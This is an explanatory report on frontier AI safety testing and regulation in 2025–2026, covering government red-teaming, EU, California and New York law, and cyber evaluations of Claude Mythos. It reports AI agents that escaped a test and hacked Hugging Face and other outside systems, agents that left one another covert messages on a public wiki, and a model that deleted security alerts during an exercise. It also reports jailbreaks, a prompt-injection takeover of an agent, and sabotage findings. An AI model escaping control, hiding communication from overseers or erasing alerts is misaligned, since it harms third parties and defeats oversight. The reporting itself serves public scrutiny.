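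The tests also helped developers directly. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave early versions to the British institute and its American counterpart. Over four rounds of testing and repairs, government red-teamers found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI said it had patched them all. Unlike ordinary attackers, the British testers could read OpenAI's internal policy and the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the answers. Their results are therefore better evidence of how many flaws there were than of how quickly a criminal would find them. OpenAI accepted that someone might discover more universal jailbreaks after launch, and it relied on account bans, rewards for reporting flaws, and rapid repairs to limit the damage.

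### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders can judge such arrangements only if companies publish what they tested and who helped. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted in April that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. According to TIME, Google published a short document 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added details of its tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

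In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the governments and other outside bodies that tested each model.

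Google replied that it was keeping its promises. A spokesperson said its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", in a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025). In April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google manager, had said that the March release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. Google planned to publish the results when the model left the experimental stage. But within days of the release, it had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google also told TIME that the British institute had received the model only after 25 March.

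Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing results, and at Seoul the companies agreed to use outside testers only "as appropriate". Google may therefore have kept to the wording, even with a report that came a few weeks late and outside tests that began after the release. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess models before deployment.

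The case against Google is stronger on openness about governments' role in testing. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain whether and how governments were involved, but for months Google did not say, even when journalists asked. The delay also made the safety report much less useful, because outsiders could not use it to question the release before the public had the model. No law in Britain or the United States required anything more, and the European Union was still drafting its code of practice for such models.

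Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no such report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He wanted regulation to replace the voluntary promises.

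Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that had become customary for major models (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Safety researchers publicly criticised the launch. They worked for xAI's competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify. Futurism reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that even the Chinese company DeepSeek published such documents.

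xAI said that it had run "dangerous capability evaluations", according to KnowTechie, but it had not released the results. It later published a model card for Grok 4. As with Gemini, the public had the model before it had the evidence. xAI was in a weaker position than Google, however, because it had launched the finished product and could not call the release an experiment.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

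Both governments also changed their testers' priorities. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on serious crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American change in June was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Besides testing American models, CAISI now had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies.

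The technical work with American developers continued. In September OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, and in about half of their attempts they could take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

At the end of September CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called in July for studies of Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, including R1 and its update R1-0528, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them, with the largest leads in software engineering and cybersecurity.

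The most widely quoted result was that a common jailbreaking technique got R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from their task. Lutnick said that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

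Critics objected to both the framing and the comparisons. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation political and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so it did not test any filters on DeepSeek's own service, whereas three of the four American models were available only through their developers, who could add protections around them.

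The test was still a fair measure of what a business gets when it downloads DeepSeek's model and builds a customer service on it. It was less informative about deliberate misuse, since someone who can strip the refusals from an open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak. The 8% figure is also limited, because it measures only how the American models handled a common technique. The British institute's experts, who could take hours and invent new methods, broke every system they tried.

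The evaluation published exact figures for DeepSeek's named models, but the government testers published nothing as detailed on how well the leading American models withstood expert attacks. The British institute did not name the systems in its comparison, and the public learned most of what CAISI found in American products from the companies. Both institutes depended on developers' cooperation for early access, which probably made it harder to publish embarrassing results. DeepSeek and the American companies have since released newer models, so the figures no longer show how their current products compare.

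## Risk assessment becomes a legal duty in Europe and the American states

Google broke no law when it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. By January 2026 the European Union and California both legally required the largest developers to assess and disclose risks, and New York had passed a similar law. All three laws let the company that built a model decide whether to release it. They differ in how much the company must tell the government and in what officials can do if they disagree.

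### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These models are so capable that they could seriously harm public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU, and the harm could spread through the many products built on them.

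The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission (EU Reporter, 2025). That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's failed bill, SB 1047. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, is well above the Act's threshold, but DeepSeek's V3 is below it.

The developer counts the operations and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Because officials can correct the presumption in both directions, the rules largely answer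 Governor Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is acceptable.

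### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of those details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign have to satisfy the AI Office of their compliance by other means.

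The code's safety chapter resembles the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. A signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or stop the model. The company defines tiers for each risk and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, normally with the help of independent evaluators, and allows a margin for error. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or withhold the model.

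The company must send the AI Office a report on the tests and its reasoning by the time it releases the model. In some cases it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The company does not need the office's approval and can release the model before officials have read the report. The public may see only a summary. Under these rules officials would have received at least an interim report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of its release, but journalists might still have had to wait.

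The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report that its model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would hold back both the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

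Kaplan was right that the code is much more specific than the Act, which mentions neither risk tiers nor a 15-day grace period. But the Act provides for a code because its own duties are so general. Meta must fulfil those duties whether or not it signs, so refusing let it choose its methods more freely but left it less certain that the AI Office would accept them.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. The company had launched Grok 4 without a safety report only three weeks earlier, so its signature on the safety chapter was a significant commitment.

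### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year the AI Office could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

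The office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its formal powers if those fail. The small staff may be part of the reason.

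The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, which are a step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name them, but KIberblick reports that most had no informal contact with the office.

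The harder cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents came to light, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

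In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to a case in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to the summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had already received documents that the companies volunteered but found them insufficient.

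Access to the models has apparently caused less disagreement. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The disputes have mostly concerned what companies must report, and the law is unclear on two points.

The EU AI Act does not make clear how much harm an incident must cause before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to leave one another messages. It filed no formal report about an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), though the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents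 might not be covered.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Its duties generally apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and the Hugging Face attack involved experimental ones. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house. The preamble to the Act supports a limited exemption for purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights. It is hard to call a model's use purely internal once the model has broken into another company's computers, but no court has ruled on this yet.

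By late November the Commission had asked many questions and issued one prominent warning, but it had apparently not fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. The Commission must normally discuss a problem with a company before ordering it to act, so the lack of such action after four months is not necessarily a sign of weakness. Without a fine or restriction so far, nobody knows whether the AI Office would overrule a developer that considered its model safe.

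### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law followed the recommendations of an expert report he had requested, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

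Legislators had narrowed the bill to win over opponents. According to a California Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. OpenAI wanted the state to do more to avoid duplicating EU rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said the EU's code already contained similar requirements and suggested that California treat companies that signed it as complying with state rules too.

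SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, harm does not count if the model only supplied information that was already public.

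A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its weights. The company sets the thresholds itself, but it must follow the framework. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The California Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally.

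Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
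- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack showed how narrow this list is. A model that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone may not meet any of the conditions. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the narrowing a mistake. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

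SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. This protection matters because outsiders usually cannot tell from a published framework whether the company follows it.

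Only the attorney general can enforce the rules for developers, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law gives no official the power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for such a model.

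The safeguards in question are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that a "High" cyber rating required them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

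Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Neither group was neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk, but anyone could compare the framework with the safety report.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer then depended on how autonomous the model was. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of more realistic,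 multi-stage attacks, it solved none of them.

OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model rarely deceived anyone but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do.

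OpenAI applied two standards of proof. It rated the model "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it was enough that its tests had not demonstrated the ability. If OpenAI had applied the stricter standard to both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. That does not prove a violation, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but not to use the same standard throughout. The case shows how much discretion an unclear framework gives the company that wrote it.

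The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is publicly known, it has taken no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

In September the Midas Project made a further accusation that was easier to check. OpenAI had said in its new Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assign every new model a tier from one to three for each of the four risks in the EU's code. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but according to the Midas Project that framework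 contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case it could have ended the argument by publishing them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its title page, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. But they closely resemble the failures that SB 53 was supposed to prevent, so the choice of older laws suggests that SB 53 was too narrow for the case.

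### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

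| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
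| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, after release | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump wanted a single national AI policy and saw state laws as an obstacle. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, so on 11 December he tried to achieve some of the same ends by executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list.

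The Commerce Department was to look especially for laws that forced developers to disclose information in ways that might violate First Amendment protections of free speech. That could threaten SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments. The administration's best argument is the one OpenAI had made against SB 1047, that the federal government should regulate frontier models rather than each state. However, no federal safety law existed to replace the state laws, so striking them down would have left mainly voluntary promises.

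Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, and a court can strike one down, but the president can't repeal one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, and Congress has since been considering several bills. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published detailed advice on how California should implement it.

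### The case for letting companies assess themselves

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which gives that advice, contains the fullest defence of the approach. Governments that act early may lock in rules that turn out to be useless, but those that wait for proof may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the tests and safeguards and disclose what they find, while the state checks whether their claims are true. One of the report's authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the expert study that first proposed this approach for California, and he now works at Anthropic, so the report is not an entirely independent assessment.

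There is also a practical argument for letting companies write their own rules. If the AI Office had to approve every frontier model, a few dozen people would have to check models as fast as companies now release them. They would either delay useful products for months or approve them without a serious look. Companies can also update their rules as the science changes. A legislature that had fixed its list of tests in 2023 would probably have left out many of the cyber exercises that OpenAI relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex.

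Critics reply that officials are checking companies against standards the companies chose. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that a developer decides what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. Access to the model does not solve this, because two companies can run similar tests and set different thresholds for safety.

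A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to make them vague. OpenAI was open to the September accusation because it had promised a specific rating for every model. Had it promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Competition and public criticism encourage companies to be more specific, and the EU's code sets a minimum by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. California sets no comparable minimum for how strict a threshold must be.

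The checks also come late, because a regulator that first sees the evidence on the day of release can react only once the public has the model. That may be enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can switch it off. Late checks are much less useful for an open-weight model, because even the Commission could not fully recall it.

Martino Lena wants a public classification of the choices behind safety claims. Companies would have to disclose these choices but would remain free to make them, and she does not propose that governments approve models in advance. The classification would make vague frameworks easier to spot and let the AI Office compare developers. It would not help an official who understood a company's choice but disagreed with it.

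## Claude Mythos and the change in White House policy, February to June 2026

In December 2025 President Trump was trying to override state laws that made developers publish their risk assessments. By June 2026 he had signed an order that asked developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them even to selected partners. The main reason for the change was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. By then the administration and Anthropic were in court over a different matter.

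### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. Anthropic could not enforce the prohibitions itself, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop that use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

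On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) explains. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

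The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the department relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage it. Under the ruling, the department could choose another supplier but not impose these penalties.

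On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

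The dispute concerned what a customer may do with a model rather than how dangerous the model is, but it gave each side a reason to distrust the other. Anthropic had refused a demand from the military, and officials had invoked national security in what Anthropic regarded as a policy disagreement.

### What the tests of Mythos measured

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. It published a full safety report without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before. Its safety framework, the policy it had written for release decisions, did not require it to withhold the model. The company had judged the risk of catastrophe under that framework to be low, and it held Mythos back largely because of the model's cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

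To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking over the machine. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

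Standard tests were of limited use in measuring the improvement. Anthropic took 35 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, and Mythos solved each one in all ten attempts, so that test can no longer show whether another model is better. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from a short description of each. Mythos reproduced 83% on the first try, compared with 67% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

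Anthropic also gave its models a set of crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits. Mythos reliably recognised the most useful flaws and could use four of them to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not consistently. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the barrier that confines an attacker who gets in, so a working exploit was not a complete attack on the browser.

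The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, or "cyber range", in a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

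UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos and published its test results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial control systems.

| Model | Company network taken over | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
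| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The difference between three and six successes out of ten could be luck, but completing Cooling Tower was new. The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected company systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Other outside testers found that Mythos could not discover a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment.

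Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and GPT-5.5 seemed to support them, since it did about as well as Mythos on some tests and OpenAI had launched it without disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks. It found that comparisons often used an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Other tests were too easy to show the difference between the models. On Epoch's combined measure, which mostly covers writing exploits, the stronger version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

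The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 organisations that Epoch examined, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools.

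The improvement in exploits alone was enough to worry a government. A flaw that nobody can use does little harm, and writing a working exploit used to require rare skill. If many more people can write one quickly, hospitals and banks have less time to install a fix before somebody attacks them.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and access also went to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran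 out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Unlike the safeguards on a public model, the classifiers on Mythos monitored for misuse but did not block anything, because defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic relied instead on choosing its partners carefully and on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. This avoided the mistaken refusals that frustrate security professionals, but it depended on controlling who could log in. In late April, Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos, after Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had got in.

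Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair as much as possible before many other companies had comparable models, which it expected within six to 12 months, perhaps without adequate safeguards. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws now took longer than finding them, so a longer delay would help only if software makers could keep up. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

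### What officials wanted and what they objected to

The administration took the threat seriously from the start. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

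Officials also wanted to use the model. Federal agencies began testing Mythos despite the president's ban on Anthropic's products, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was among those with access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House for talks that both sides called productive. By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that other agencies did not want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation.

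Anthropic next proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120, but the White House opposed the plan. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives two reasons, both first reported by the Wall Street Journal. Officials were concerned about security, and the unauthorised access had just shown that even a small group of users could be hard to control. They also feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the new users without slowing down the government's own work.

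Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an administration official anonymously confirmed the objection to Bloomberg. These reports do not mention any legal power to stop the expansion. The second objection also had little to do with danger, since it concerned the government's place in the queue.

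Each side had a reasonable case. Every new user is another account that someone can steal, and a leak of Mythos could have affected the whole country. But a power company outside the programme could not use the model to search for flaws in its own systems, and attackers would eventually have something similar. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as officials had opposed adding in April. Anthropic said it had first worked closely with its partners and the US government for several weeks, and it required each new organisation to meet its security standards before getting access.

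The episode helps explain why an administration that disliked regulation wanted early access to models. It could leave a product alone if any problems could be fixed after launch, but a model that finds flaws in every major operating system gives attackers an advantage on its first day unless defenders have already fixed those flaws. Officials who had just fought Anthropic over military use were also probably uncomfortable that the company had chosen the first partners itself. Hegseth told Congress on 30 April that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making" role over what the Pentagon did.

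### From the May draft to the June order

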